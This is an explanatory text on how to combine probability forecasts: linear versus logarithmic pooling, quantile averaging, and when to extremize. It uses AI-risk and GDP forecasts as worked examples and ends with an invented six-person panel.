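The logarithmic pool takes the geometric mean of the odds. It suits forecasters who are all estimating the same thing, if their errors are as likely to multiply the odds by ten as to divide them by ten. Suppose the panel's combined knowledge supports an estimate of 0.1%, but half the members say 1% and half say 0.01%. The logarithmic pool gives 0.1%. The linear pool gives 0.5%, because the high answers pull the average up much further than the low answers pull it down.

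The *median* is the middle forecast in order of size. It suits a panel where most members answer sensibly but a few misread the question or type an extra zero, because it stays the same however extreme those few answers are.

For a quantity such as GDP growth, each forecaster has a whole distribution. Let *F*ᵢ(*x*) be the chance that forecaster *i* gives to an outcome of *x* or less. The linear pool averages these chances at every value of *x*:

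*F*(*x*) = Σ *w*ᵢ*F*ᵢ(*x*)

*Quantile averaging* works on the values instead. Let *Q*ᵢ(*u*) be the value that forecaster *i* thinks the outcome has a chance *u* of falling below. The combined forecast is

*Q*(*u*) = Σ *w*ᵢ*Q*ᵢ(*u*)

so its median is the average of the medians and its 90th percentile is the average of the 90th percentiles. *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions* (2023) uses the terms vertical and horizontal combining for the two methods. On a graph with *x* along the bottom and *F*(*x*) up the side, the linear pool averages the curves vertically and quantile averaging averages them horizontally. Quantile averaging suits forecasters who are right about how uncertain the outcome is, but whose ranges sit a little too high or too low by accident.

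### Combining 20% and 0.12%

In the adversarial collaboration on AI risk, the concerned group's median was 20% and the sceptics' was 0.12%. With equal weights, the linear pool is (20 + 0.12)/2 = 10.1%.

For the logarithmic pool, the analyst converts the probabilities to odds and takes their geometric mean. A probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4, and 0.12% is odds of 1 to 832. The geometric mean of these odds is 1 to √(4 × 832), or about 1 to 57.7, which is a probability of 1/58.7 = 1.7%.

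The median depends on who was invited. The organisers chose 11 people from each side. If everyone had given their own group's median and the organisers had invited one more person from one side, the overall median would have been that side's median.

| Panel | Median | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 sceptics, 11 concerned | 0.12% | 9.6% | 1.5% |
| 11 sceptics, 11 concerned | 10.1% | 10.1% | 1.7% |
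| 11 sceptics, 12 concerned | 20% | 10.5% | 1.9% |

Adding one sceptic makes the median about 84 times smaller and adding one concerned member doubles it, while the two pools hardly change. Members of a real group give different answers, so the median would change less abruptly, but on a divided panel it would still depend mostly on which side has more members. The median is a good summary only when the forecasts cluster around one value.

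### The debate over averaging odds

Forecasters have argued for years on internet forums about whether to average probabilities or log odds. The first argument for log odds is that the linear pool barely responds to changes in low forecasts. If the sceptics had said 0.0012% instead of 0.12%, the linear pool would have fallen only from 10.06% to 10.00%, while the logarithmic pool would have fallen tenfold, to 0.17%. A sceptic with strong evidence that the risk is a hundred times smaller would therefore have had almost no effect on the linear pool.

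Another advantage of the logarithmic pool is that, if the groups agree on the strength of new evidence, the analyst gets the same result by updating before or after pooling. Suppose both groups see a warning sign that they consider ten times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. The concerned group moves from 20% to 71% and the sceptics from 0.12% to 1.2%. The logarithmic pool of the new forecasts is 14.8%, which is also what the analyst would get by updating the old pool of 1.7%. With the linear pool, the order matters. Averaging the new forecasts gives 36%, while updating the old average of 10.1% gives 53%.

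The main argument for averaging probabilities instead is that the probabilities of alternatives must add up to 100%. The forum post *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives an example that fits LEAP's slow, moderate and rapid scenarios, exactly one of which has to be the best match. Suppose three experts each give 50% to a different scenario and 25% to each of the others. The linear pool gives each scenario one third. The logarithmic pool gives each one 32.5%, which adds up to only 97.4%. The analyst can rescale the three to 100%, but then the probability of rapid progress depends on whether the survey also asked about the other two scenarios.

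The property involving new evidence is also less of an advantage than it seems, because the evidence should change the weights. Suppose the warning sign is certain to appear if a catastrophe is coming and has a 10% chance of appearing otherwise. Beforehand, the concerned group gave the sign a 28% chance of appearing and the sceptics gave it about 10%. By Bayes' rule, the concerned group's weight should rise from 50% to 73% once it appears. With the new weights, the linear pool of the updated forecasts is 53%, the same as the result of updating the old pool directly.

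The last argument for averaging probabilities concerns decisions. Suppose a precaution costs $5 million and prevents a loss of $100 million if the event happens. If each group is equally likely to be right, the expected loss is half of $20 million plus half of $0.12 million, or about $10 million, so the precaution is worth twice its price. Someone using the logarithmic pool would estimate the expected loss at $1.7 million and reject the precaution. A single forecast of 0% would bring the logarithmic pool to zero, however large the possible loss.

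Commenters on the post report that, on single yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, medians and averages of log odds consistently beat averages of probabilities. One commenter also simulates calibrated experts who observe the same developing situation at random times. Those who look later know more and tend to give more extreme forecasts, so a method that gives extreme forecasts more influence does better. These results are good evidence about how to combine forecasts from people who follow the same news at different speeds. They are weaker evidence about how to combine forecasts for 2100, because a site can score only questions that have resolved, and people who disagree about 2100 mostly do so for reasons other than how recently they checked the news.

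Another exchange under the post shows why the forecasts alone can't tell us which average to use. Suppose nine people put the chance of winning a lottery at 1 in 100 million and a tenth puts it at 1 in 10. The linear pool is 1%, which is absurd, and the logarithmic pool is a more sensible 1 in 20 million. Suppose instead that the question is whether someone will catch, within a year, a virus containing a certain genetic sequence. Nine people guess 1 in 100 million from the length of the sequence. The tenth has looked it up, found it in every known variant of the virus that causes COVID-19, and says 1 in 10. The forecasts are the same as before, but the linear pool is now far closer to the truth than the logarithmic pool.

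The choice is also linked to how the analyst scores forecasts. Suppose the analyst can't decide between 20% and 0.12% and picks one at random. Reporting the linear pool instead improves the expected Brier score by 0.0099, whether or not the catastrophe happens. Krüger proves that this gain never depends on the outcome, for the Brier score and the wider family of scores that his paper covers. The logarithmic pool likewise improves the expected *logarithmic score*, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, by 0.095 whatever the outcome. The logarithmic score heavily penalises a forecast of 0.0012% for an event that happens, whereas the Brier score barely distinguishes it from 0.12%. An analyst who cares about that difference therefore has some reason to prefer averaging log odds.

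### Pooling whole distributions

For forecasts of quantities, the linear pool and quantile averaging give the same mean. The linear pool's variance includes both the forecasters' own uncertainty and the disagreement between them, while quantile averaging leaves the disagreement out. If the forecasters all have normal distributions, averaging their quantiles gives a normal distribution whose mean and standard deviation are the averages of theirs.

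The table compares the methods for two forecasters of GDP growth, who nearly agree about a near date but not about a far one.

| | Near date | Far date |
|---|---|---|
| Central forecasts | 2.9% and 3.1% | 1% and 5% |
| Each person's standard deviation | 0.5 points | 2 points |
| Standard deviation, linear pool | 0.51 points | 2.83 points |
| Standard deviation, quantile averaging | 0.50 points | 2.00 points |
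| Chance of growth above 4% (near) or 7% (far), linear pool | 2.5% | 8.0% |
| The same chance, quantile averaging | 2.3% | 2.3% |

At the near date, the pooled variance is 0.5² + 0.1² = 0.26, so disagreement adds almost nothing. At the far date, it is 2² + 2² = 8, so disagreement doubles the variance. The linear pool then gives more than three times the probability that averaged quantiles give, both for very fast growth and for the economy shrinking by more than 1% a year. The choice of method would therefore make a large difference to a government planning for either extreme.

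Quantile averaging is especially problematic for dates. In the adversarial collaboration, the median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the sceptics. Averaging these gives about 2248, roughly two centuries from either group's median. A linear pool keeps both views, giving a substantial chance that the change comes this century and a substantial chance that it is still centuries away.

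Averaged dates also depend heavily on a few very late answers. For *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018, asking when a single, broadly capable AI system would be able to do 99% of the tasks that people are paid to do. The median respondent gave even odds within 50 years, while the average answer was 106 years. The researchers preferred the median of the respondents' fitted distributions, which gave 56 years.

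Fifteen of the 164 people who completed the survey gave answers of more than 5,000 years, which the researchers took to mean "never" and left out of the calculations. "Never" can't be averaged with a date, but a linear pool can include these people by giving each a probability of zero at every date. With 15 such people out of 164, the pooled chance could never pass 91%. This makes the linear pool the safer choice for questions about when, if ever, something will happen. Grace and colleagues used it in their survey of AI researchers, averaging a curve for each respondent.

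### Why averages of good forecasts are too cautious

A forecaster of quantities is *calibrated* if outcomes fall below their 10th percentile 10% of the time, below their median half of the time, and so on. For yes-or-no events, calibration means that events given an 80% chance happen 80% of the time. A linear pool, which is a weighted average of forecasters' probabilities, is usually not calibrated even when each forecaster is. Ranjan and Gneiting proved this for yes-or-no forecasts in 2010, and Hora had proved a similar result for quantities in 2004. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (Gneiting and Ranjan, 2011) brought the results together and showed that the linear pool is too spread out.

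The proof for quantities is short:

1. For each outcome, note the percentile of each forecaster's distribution at which it landed. If a forecaster is calibrated, these percentiles spread evenly from 0 to 100 over many questions.
2. The outcome's percentile in the linear pool is the weighted average of its percentiles in the forecasters' distributions.
3. When forecasters differ, this average varies less than the individual percentiles do. Outcomes therefore land near the middle of the pool too often and in its tails too rarely.

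The same thing happens with yes-or-no events. Suppose two forecasters start at 50%, and each then sees a separate piece of evidence that multiplies or divides the odds by four. Each forecasts either 80% or 20%, and each is calibrated. When both forecast 80%, the linear pool is 80%, and so is the logarithmic pool, which averages log odds. But the two pieces of evidence together give odds of 16 to 1, so the event happens 94% of the time. The main reason for sharpening is that no average can be higher than the highest forecast.

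Krüger measures how far the linear pool overstates uncertainty. Suppose each forecaster's stated variance matches their squared error on average. The pool's variance is then the average individual variance plus the disagreement, while its squared error is the average individual variance minus the disagreement, because averaging cancels some of the errors. The pool's variance therefore exceeds its squared error by twice the disagreement. If disagreement like that at the near date were typical, the pool would have a variance of 0.26 and a squared error of 0.24.

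For the far date, the same calculation gives a stated variance of 8 and a squared error of zero. Two honest and realistic forecasters could therefore be regularly four points apart only if their errors cancelled perfectly every time. If their errors were unrelated, their typical gap would be about 2.8 points. A panel that regularly disagrees by much more than its members' own ranges allow therefore probably includes people who are overconfident or biased, and in that case the extra width of the linear pool is useful. Gneiting and Ranjan likewise explain that linear pools do well in practice because individual forecasts are often too narrow. The AI Digest respondents' ranges for AI companies' revenue were too narrow in this way.

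The evidence on quantile averaging is mixed. *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler, 2013) found that averaging quantiles did better than the linear pool on forecasts of GDP growth and inflation from the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, even where the linear pool was already too narrow. A narrower forecast can still do better there because the shape of the distribution matters as well as its width. *Forecast Uncertainty, Disagreement, and the Linear Pool* (Knüppel and Krüger, 2021) suggests another way to drop the disagreement, by moving all the distributions to a common centre before pooling them. This beat the ordinary linear pool in simulations and on inflation forecasts. The argument for it assumes that forecasters state their own uncertainty correctly.

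Cooke (2022), in *Averaging Quantiles, Variance Shrinkage, and Overconfidence*, found a less favourable result in 49 studies of experts' judgements. Averaged quantiles gave the narrowest ranges, but a statistical test rejected their accuracy at the 5% level in 28 of the studies, compared with the two or three expected if they had been accurate. The result may differ from that for economic forecasts because the forecasters differ. Professional economists use much the same data and face the same questions every quarter, while experts on a one-off question may be more overconfident, in which case averaging away their disagreement would leave too little uncertainty.

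Quantile averaging isn't calibrated even in the results that favor it. Krüger proves that when the forecasters are realistic, averaged quantiles are still too cautious, though no more so than the linear pool. An analyst therefore can't choose a method by looking for one that preserves calibration.

### Averaging probabilities or yearly rates

Analysts face another choice when forecasters estimate risk per year. Suppose one forecaster thinks a catastrophe has a constant rate of 0.1% a year and another thinks the rate is 2%. At a constant rate *r*, the chance of at least one event within *t* years is 1 − e^(−*rt*). The analyst can convert each rate to a probability and average the results, or average the rates to 1.05% and convert that to a probability.

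| Horizon | 1 year | 25 years | 75 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| First forecaster's probability | 0.10% | 2.5% | 7.2% |
| Second forecaster's probability | 1.98% | 39% | 78% |
| Average of the probabilities | 1.04% | 21% | 42% |
| Probability from the average rate | 1.04% | 23% | 55% |
| Pooled yearly rate at that time, if the probabilities are averaged | 1.04% | 0.83% | 0.47% |

The choice of what to average makes no difference over one year. Over 75 years, the two choices give 42% and 55%, with the same forecasters and weights.

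The gap arises because averaging probabilities makes the pooled yearly rate fall over time. Each year without a catastrophe is evidence for the forecaster who expected fewer of them. The first forecaster gave a 93% chance of 75 years without one, and the second gave 22%. After those 75 years, weights that started equal are 80.6% and 19.4%, and the pooled rate is 0.806 × 0.1% + 0.194 × 2% = 0.47%. It eventually approaches 0.1%, the lower of the two rates. *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology* (2025) likewise applies the linear pool to forecasts of waiting times, averaging each source's chance that the event has happened by each date.

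Weitzman (1998), in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, found the same effect in discount rates, the yearly percentages by which economists reduce the value of future money. He argued that people who don't know which rate will apply in the distant future should average the discount *factors*, meaning the present value of a future dollar under each rate. Suppose the rate is equally likely to be 1% or 5%. A payment of $100 in a century is worth $36.79 today at 1% and $0.67 at 5%, for an average of $18.73. Discounting at the average rate of 3% gives only $4.98. For more distant payments, nearly all of the expected value comes from the case with the lowest rate, so the effective rate falls towards the lowest rate. Cropper, Freeman and colleagues (2014), in *Declining Discount Rates*, note that the UK and France have adopted discount rates that decline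 with the horizon.

The same mathematics has the opposite effect on quantities that grow. If one forecaster expects AI investment to grow by 20% a year and another expects 40%, averaging their forecasts and averaging their growth rates both give 1.3 times today's level after one year. After ten years, averaging the forecasts gives 17.6 times today's level, while averaging the growth rates gives 13.8 times. The pooled growth rate rises because the forecaster who expects faster growth accounts for more and more of the average.

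The right choice depends on what the forecasters disagree about. If there is one true yearly rate and each forecaster is equally likely to be right about it, the analyst should average their probabilities for the whole period. Averaging the yearly rates would be right if the danger changed from year to year, with the rate equally likely to be 0.1% or 2% each year. Most long-run disputes about AI are of the first kind, since people disagree about how dangerous the technology is. An analyst should therefore extend each person's forecast to the date in question before averaging, and should be suspicious of a published figure for 2100 obtained by extending a panel's average yearly risk.

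### Choosing by the cause of the disagreement

We won't know in time which method is best for 2100, so the analyst has to choose on other grounds. Epidemiologists have the same problem when they combine models of what would happen under policies that may never be adopted. In *Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty*, Howerton, Runge and colleagues (2023) recommend choosing the method according to why the predictions differ. They tested the idea on simulated outbreaks in a population of 1,000 over a year, with four models that assumed different transmission rates.

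In one test, two models also assumed that immunity wears off and two assumed that it doesn't. If it wears off, people can catch the disease again, so it can persist and total cases can reach 1,500 to 2,000. Averaging quantiles put much of the probability between 1,000 and 1,500 cases, which fell between the main outcomes the models predicted. The linear pool scored better on 84% of the simulated outcomes. In another test, the models predicted the peak number of weekly cases, which hardly depends on whether immunity lasts, and the true transmission rate was the average of the four assumed rates. The models' differences were then like random errors, and quantile averaging scored better 71% of the time.

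The simulations show that the rule works when the analyst knows why the predictions disagree, since Howerton and colleagues built the truth from the same kind of model as the predictions. With real forecasters the analyst has to judge the cause, but the earlier evidence helps. Disagreement that persists after people have shared their arguments suggests that they hold rival models, while forecasts that move closer together when people see the same facts suggest that they had different information.

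| Main reason for the disagreement | Yes-or-no event | Quantity |
|---|---|---|
| Private information or random error about the same thing | Logarithmic pool | Quantile averaging |
| Rival models, one of which may be right | Linear pool | Linear pool |
| A few careless or extreme answers | Median | Median of the distributions |

By this rule, the logarithmic pool or quantile averaging suits forecasts of next year's benchmark scores, and the linear pool suits forecasts of an AI catastrophe by 2100. Many panels need both approaches. Howerton and colleagues point out that predictions may fall into groups with similar assumptions, and that these panels need one method within groups and another across them. For AI risk, an analyst could use the logarithmic pool within the sceptical group and within the concerned group, where people mostly share a model and differ in details, and then combine the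 two results with the linear pool.

The weights in that last step are the chances that each group's model is right. A linear pool of 20% and 0.12% gives 10.1% if the chances are equal, 5.1% if the concerned group has a one-in-four chance of being right and 2.1% if it has a one-in-ten chance. The logarithmic pool gives 1.7%, which matches a linear pool in which the concerned group has an 8% chance of being right. An analyst who uses the logarithmic pool with equal weights for two rival models is therefore acting as if the sceptics were 92% likely to be right.

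Using different averaging methods for different dates can produce contradictions. Suppose two forecasters put the chance of some milestone at 90% and 99.9% by 2030, and at 92% and 99.95% by 2035. The logarithmic pool for 2030 is 99.0% and the linear pool for 2035 is 96.0%, so the combined chance falls, even though any milestone reached by 2030 has also been reached by 2035. The simplest remedy is to use the method that suits the furthest date for every date. This makes little difference where the forecasters nearly agree about the near dates, because the methods then give almost the same answer.

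When the cause of the disagreement is unclear, Howerton and colleagues suggest checking whether different methods lead to the same decision. A precaution that is worthwhile whenever the risk exceeds 1% is justified under both the logarithmic pool (1.7%) and the linear pool (10.1%). One that is worthwhile only above 5% is justified under the linear pool but not the logarithmic pool, so the person deciding has to judge how likely it is that the concerned group's model is right.

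## How far to sharpen the combined forecast

An average can't be more extreme than the most extreme forecast in the panel, so the analyst may want to *sharpen* (or *extremize*) it by moving it further from 50% or from a base rate. There is good evidence that this improves forecasts for the next few months. Nobody can check whether it improves forecasts for 2050 or 2100, where sharpening can change the combined forecast more than the choice of weights does.

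### Adding up separate evidence

Sharpening is right when people start from the same prior and each holds evidence that the others lack. Let *ℓ*₀ be the log odds of the shared prior. Forecaster *i* sees evidence that shifts the log odds by *e*ᵢ, and so gives a forecast with log odds *ℓ*ᵢ = *ℓ*₀ + *e*ᵢ. If the pieces of evidence are independent once we know whether the event happens, someone who saw all *N* of them would add up the shifts:

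*ℓ* = *ℓ*₀ + Σ *e*ᵢ = Σ *ℓ*ᵢ − (*N* − 1)*ℓ*₀

The last term is there because every forecast already contains the prior, which should count only once.

If two people each start at 50% and reach 70%, there is nothing to subtract, because the log odds of 50% are 0. Each person's odds are 7 to 3, and multiplying them gives 49 to 9, or 84%. If two people each start at 10% and reach 20%, each has seen evidence that multiplies the odds by 2.25. Applying that factor twice to the starting odds of 1 to 9 gives odds of 0.5625, or 36%.

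For the second pair, moving the average away from 50% would have been a mistake, because it would have pushed the forecast below 20%. The correct direction depends on the prior, as the table shows for two forecasts of 20%.

| Shared prior | Correct combined forecast |
|---|---|
| 1% | 86% |
| 10% | 36% |
| 20% | 20% |
| 50% | 6% |

The two forecasts are the same in every row, so the analyst can't sharpen them correctly without knowing where the forecasters started.

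### When there is nothing left to add

Most people's evidence overlaps. Suppose ten people start at 50% and each raises their log odds by 1, which takes them to 73%. For each person, 0.9 of that rise comes from news all ten have read and 0.1 from something only that person knows. Counting the shared news once gives the correct combined rise of 0.9 + 10 × 0.1 = 1.9, or a forecast of 87%. Treating all their evidence as separate would give a rise of 10, or a forecast of 99.995%.

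If forecasters have seen the same evidence but started from different priors, sharpening is unjustified. Forecaster *i* has log odds of *m*ᵢ + *e*, where *m*ᵢ is a personal prior and *e* is the shared evidence. The average of these log odds is the average prior plus *e*, so it already includes all the evidence. Multiplying it by a factor above 1 counts the evidence more than once and exaggerates the average prior.

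The adversarial collaboration on AI risk comes close to this case, since the two sides spent weeks sharing their arguments. The logarithmic pool of their medians, 20% and 0.12%, is 1.7%. Multiplying the pool's log odds by 1.73, a factor with some theoretical support, gives 0.09%, which is lower than the sceptics' own median.

### Fitting the factor

The usual formula multiplies the average log odds by a factor *a*. A more general version measures from a base rate with log odds *b*:

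*ℓ* = *b* + *a* × (average log odds − *b*)

When *a* = 1, the average stays the same. A larger *a* sharpens it, and a smaller *a* pulls it towards the base rate. When *b* = 0, the base rate is 50% and the formula reduces to the usual one.

The analyst fits *a* by finding the value that would have given the best score on questions that have already resolved. If events to which a panel gave 70% happened 80% of the time, and those to which it gave 30% happened 20% of the time, the best value of *a* is ln(4)/ln(7/3), or about 1.64. With 69 such questions, the 95% margin of error is about ±0.7, so the data would not quite rule out *a* = 1. With 38, the number of XPT questions that had resolved by mid-2025, the margin is about ±0.9.

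Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014), in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, combined forecasts with a formula that has a single parameter, which makes it hard to overfit. It beat several widely used methods on forecasts of 69 geopolitical events by more than 1,300 people.

In the same year, Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014) explained why such a correction helps, in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*. First, probabilities can't go above 100% or below 0%, so random errors push their average towards 50%. Suppose the evidence supports 95%, but half the panel says 81% and half says 98.8%. These errors are the same size in log odds, but the average probability is 90%. Second, forecasters who know they are missing information sensibly stay closer to 50% than the panel's combined knowledge would justify.

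Only the second reason clearly applies to the logarithmic pool, which gives 95% in this example. A factor fitted to averages of probabilities may therefore be too large for averages of log odds.

Sharpening gave a moderate gain in more recent data. On 899 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, the average log odds had a logarithmic score of 0.370 (lower is better). Multiplying the average by about 1.55, the best factor in hindsight, improved the score to 0.350. Sharpening away from 36%, the share of questions that resolved "yes", instead of away from 50% improved it to 0.340, but nobody knew that share in advance.

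### Bias, information and noise

The right sharpening factor depends on why forecasts differ. *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) presents a model that estimates the reasons from many resolved questions. It illustrates the model's three parts, bias, information and noise, with a researcher who tosses a fair coin twice and asks for the chance of two heads, which is 25%.

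- *Information* is variation that tracks the outcome. A forecaster who learns the first toss says 0% after tails and 50% after heads.
- *Bias* is a consistent error in one direction. A forecaster who wrongly thinks the coin lands heads 60% of the time says 36%.
- *Noise* is variation unrelated to the outcome. A forecaster who hears the result of some other toss, and mistakes it for the first one, also says 0% or 50%, but for no good reason.

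Averaging reduces noise, while sharpening combines information that different people hold. If forecasts differ only because of noise, an analyst who sharpens them treats random errors as evidence.

A calculation with the model shows how much this matters when two people forecast an event with a 50% base rate. Each has an information level of 0.2, on a scale where 1 means knowing the outcome for certain, and their information doesn't overlap. The factor here multiplies their average on the probit scale, which resembles log odds but uses the normal curve.

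| Noise in each forecast | Best factor |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3 |
| 0.2 | 1.0 |
| 1.0 | 0.3 |

Without noise, the analyst should sharpen the average strongly. When there is as much noise as information, the plain average is best, and with more noise the analyst should pull it towards 50%. In a large panel, unrelated noise mostly cancels out, so the best sharpening factor is higher. Mistakes that the members share, perhaps because they all found the same bad argument convincing, don't cancel out however large the panel is.

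Satopää and colleagues applied the model to questions from the IARPA tournament that were open for at most 180 days. Noise was the largest source of error 30 days before the outcome. Removing it would have cut a typical group's Brier score by about half, while removing bias or supplying the missing information would each have cut it by about a quarter. Untrained people working alone had a noise level of about 1, compared with 0.28 for superforecasters.

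Superforecasters' predictions may also have been too extreme shortly before a question closed. In the last ten days, their forecasts became more biased than those of ordinary teams, and the researchers tentatively attribute this to competition for first place. Sharpening forecasts that are already too extreme would increase the error.

### From two months to 2050

A later study by the same team, *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2022), comes closest to testing how sharpening should vary with the horizon. It compared ways of combining forecasts made 1 to 60 days before the outcome. One method shifted the panel's average up or down by a fitted amount and multiplied it by a fitted factor. To forecast each question, the researchers fitted both numbers on all the other questions.

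The fitted correction removed more bias and combined more information than weighting people by accuracy. But it reduced bias less as the horizon lengthened, and at the longest horizons it sometimes added noise. The problem was worst for untrained teams, for which the researchers had the least data. They suspect the method treated random variation as information. For superforecasters, the plain average did as well as any fitted method except at short horizons.

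The researchers attribute the pattern to how information reaches people. When the Syrian civil war began in 2011, hardly anyone had inside information about how it would end. As an outcome approaches, news appears and some people notice it sooner than others, which gives the analyst separate evidence to combine. For long-range forecasts, they recommend giving everyone relevant base rates and then averaging their forecasts.

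In the study, however, moving the average away from 50% still helped untrained people at the longer horizons, mainly by correcting their habit of staying too close to 50%. Combining what they knew contributed much less to the improvement.

All of this evidence concerns horizons of two months or less, and there are several reasons not to apply the fitted factors to 2050. The researchers worded the tournament's questions so that "yes" meant a change from the status quo, and only about 19% of those changes happened. Pushing low forecasts lower tends to improve accuracy when changes are that rare, but it would have made the AI forecasts worse. In the XPT, the experts gave an 8.6% chance to the gold-level Olympiad result by July 2025 and the superforecasters gave 2.3%. Sharpening by a factor of 1.73 from a base rate of 50% would have cut these to 1.6% and 0.15%. A single event can't show that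 a factor is wrong, but both groups underestimated AI progress on other benchmarks too.

The best factor can also change within a few years. By Metaculus's own measure, its combined forecasts were underconfident by 22% before 2020 and by about 4% in the period that followed. A factor fitted to the early forecasts would have sharpened the later ones too much. No one can fit a factor to AI forecasts made 24 years ahead, because no set of such forecasts has resolved.

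### A factor that needs no track record

Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, give a way to choose a sharpening factor without past data. They imagine an opponent who picks what each expert knows so that the analyst's method does as badly as possible. The main constraint on the opponent is, roughly, that each extra expert's information adds less than the one before. The analyst knows the prior and the experts' forecasts, but not how their information overlaps.

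If all the experts know the same thing, the best factor is 1. If their information is completely separate, it can be as high as the number of experts, *k*. The factor with the best guarantee is a compromise:

*a* = *k*(√(3*k*² − 3*k* + 1) − 2)/(*k*² − *k* − 1)

This gives a factor of 1.29 for two experts, 1.53 for five and 1.62 for ten, approaching √3 (about 1.73) as the panel grows. In the paper's opening example, growth has averaged 3% a year and three models predict 3.5%, 1.5% and −1% for next year. Their average is 1.33%, and applying the factor for three forecasts, 1.42, moves the combined forecast to 0.64%.

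Another example in the paper shows why sharpening should help even when evidence overlaps in meaning. Two people each see one toss of a coin whose chance of heads could be anything from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. Someone who sees heads should estimate the chance of heads at two-thirds. If both see heads, the correct estimate is three-quarters, which is 1.5 times as far from the prior of one half, so the right factor is 1.5.

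Neyman and Roughgarden note that a factor of this size agrees with the empirical findings of Satopää and Ungar (2015), who sharpened weighted averages of quantities by moving them away from their long-run mean. *Extremizing with the logistic model* gives an intuitive interpretation of the factor. If each forecaster's log odds are on average only a fraction *λ* of what the full evidence supports, the best factor is 1/*λ*, so a factor of 1.73 corresponds to a *λ* of about 58%.

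The guarantee is the share of the possible improvement over the prior that the analyst can be sure of getting, and it is small when there are many experts. For two experts, the share is 76% with sharpening and 71% with a plain average. For 50 experts, these shares fall to about 5% and 3.7%. The theorem covers estimates of quantities under squared error, so applying it to log odds requires an extra assumption.

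The need for a prior is a bigger problem for long-run AI forecasts. The XPT's AI experts gave a median chance of 12% for an AI catastrophe by 2100. Sharpening this by a factor of 1.73 on the log odds gives 3% if the base rate is 50% and 48% if it is 1%. *Extremizing and Antiextremizing in Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* also defines sharpening as a move away from the base rate, not from one half. On several public data sets, its method pulled the average probability back towards the base rate in 18% to 73% of cases. This happened much more often when some forecasts were above the base rate and others below. For instance, forecasts of 30% and 4% average 17%, but the correct combination is 14% if the forecasters share a prior of 10% and have independent evidence.

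### Whether long-run forecasters have anything to add up

The strongest reason to use *a* = 1 at long horizons is that most of the disagreement about AI risk remained after the debates, so it seems to come mainly from different priors and models. Multiplying the average doesn't show which of those are right.

A factor below 1 can also make sense where forecasters are overconfident or share the same mistakes, as long as people agree on a base rate. GDP growth is a suitable example. The AI specialists' median forecast in the 2026 survey was 3.0% for the years up to 2050, compared with a recent rate of 2.4%. Pulling the forecast halfway back to the recent rate gives 2.7%, and sharpening it by a factor of 1.73 gives 3.4%. For an AI catastrophe, the sceptics and the concerned group start from different base rates, so pulling the average towards either rate would give that side more weight.

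Supporters of sharpening can reply that long-run forecasters have private information too. A chip engineer, an economist and a biologist each know different things relevant to 2050, and staff at AI companies know about unreleased systems. In a 25-year study of world politics by Tetlock and colleagues, specialists beat generalists on nuclear proliferation, which suggests that such knowledge can be useful for decades. But Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose variables that change slowly and have known causes, to give forecasters a fair chance. The reply makes it plausible that the best factor for 2050 is above 1, but provides no way to estimate it.

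Better surveys could help analysts decide how far to sharpen. Satopää and colleagues suggest that forecasters first settle on a base rate and then update it with what they know about the case. A survey that recorded both numbers would show how much evidence each person claims to have. If two people both say 5%, but one started from 1% and the other from 5%, only the first has seen anything that changed their mind. Satopää and colleagues also suggest giving everyone the same information before they forecast, which reduces the need for sharpening. By the same reasoning, a panel that has debated a question needs less sharpening than one whose members answered alone.

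### When to sharpen

The analyst should sharpen only where resolved questions at similar horizons support the fitted factor. Those questions should cover similar subjects and come from the same panel or one very like it. The analyst should fit the factor on some of them, check that it improves the score on the rest, and leave the forecast unsharpened (*a* = 1) if the factor's margin of error includes 1. This rule may justify sharpening the 2027 forecasts of a panel with a long record on one-year questions, but it rules out sharpening for 2050 and 2100.

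Sharpening the forecasts for some dates and not others can produce contradictions. If a panel gives a milestone a 70% chance by the end of 2027 and 75% by 2030, sharpening only the earlier forecast by a factor of 1.4 raises it to 77%, above the later one. The simplest fix is to leave the whole series unsharpened and report the 77% separately.

Analysts who sharpen a forecast should also publish the unsharpened number, the sharpening factor, the base rate and the number of resolved questions used to fit the factor. A reader who sees only "77%" can't tell whether the panel was that confident or the sharpening raised the number.

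## A complete worked combination and how to check one

At the end of 2026, six invented people forecast whether AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does at least $100 billion of damage, a question modeled on one of LEAP's. Each person gives one probability that this happens by the end of 2027 and another for the end of 2050.

| | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
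| By the end of 2027 | 3% | 4% | 5% | 5% | 6% | 8% |
| By the end of 2050 | 6% | 7% | 10% | 30% | 70% | 95% |

With equal weights, the linear pool, the logarithmic pool and the median give 5.2%, 4.9% and 5.0% for 2027. For 2050 they give 36%, 32% and 20%. An analyst could therefore skip most of the work of combining the forecasts for 2027, but not for 2050.

### From six answers to one number

**Wording.** The analyst first reads the written explanations to check whether the forecasters interpreted the question the same way. "AI will cause" could cover only an AI system acting on its own, or it could also cover crimes that people commit with AI's help. If A, B and C had used the narrower meaning, their low forecasts for 2050 would answer a different question. But all six count an AI-assisted cyberattack, so the wording doesn't explain the gap.

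**Coherence across dates.** An event can't be less likely by a later deadline than by an earlier one. Suppose B's form says 7% by 2027 and 4% by 2050, and B confirms having swapped the two. Leaving the mistake in would change the panel's forecasts from 5.2% and 36.3% to 5.7% and 35.8%. Karger and colleagues contacted participants whose scenario probabilities didn't add up to one or whose conditional forecasts contradicted their overall ones, and the corrections made little difference to the combined forecasts. They still had to drop more than a tenth of the economists from some parts of their variance analysis because the fitted distributions were inconsistent with each other. Dropping people is riskier than correcting them, since leaving out F would lower the panel's 2050 forecast from 36.3% to 24.6%.

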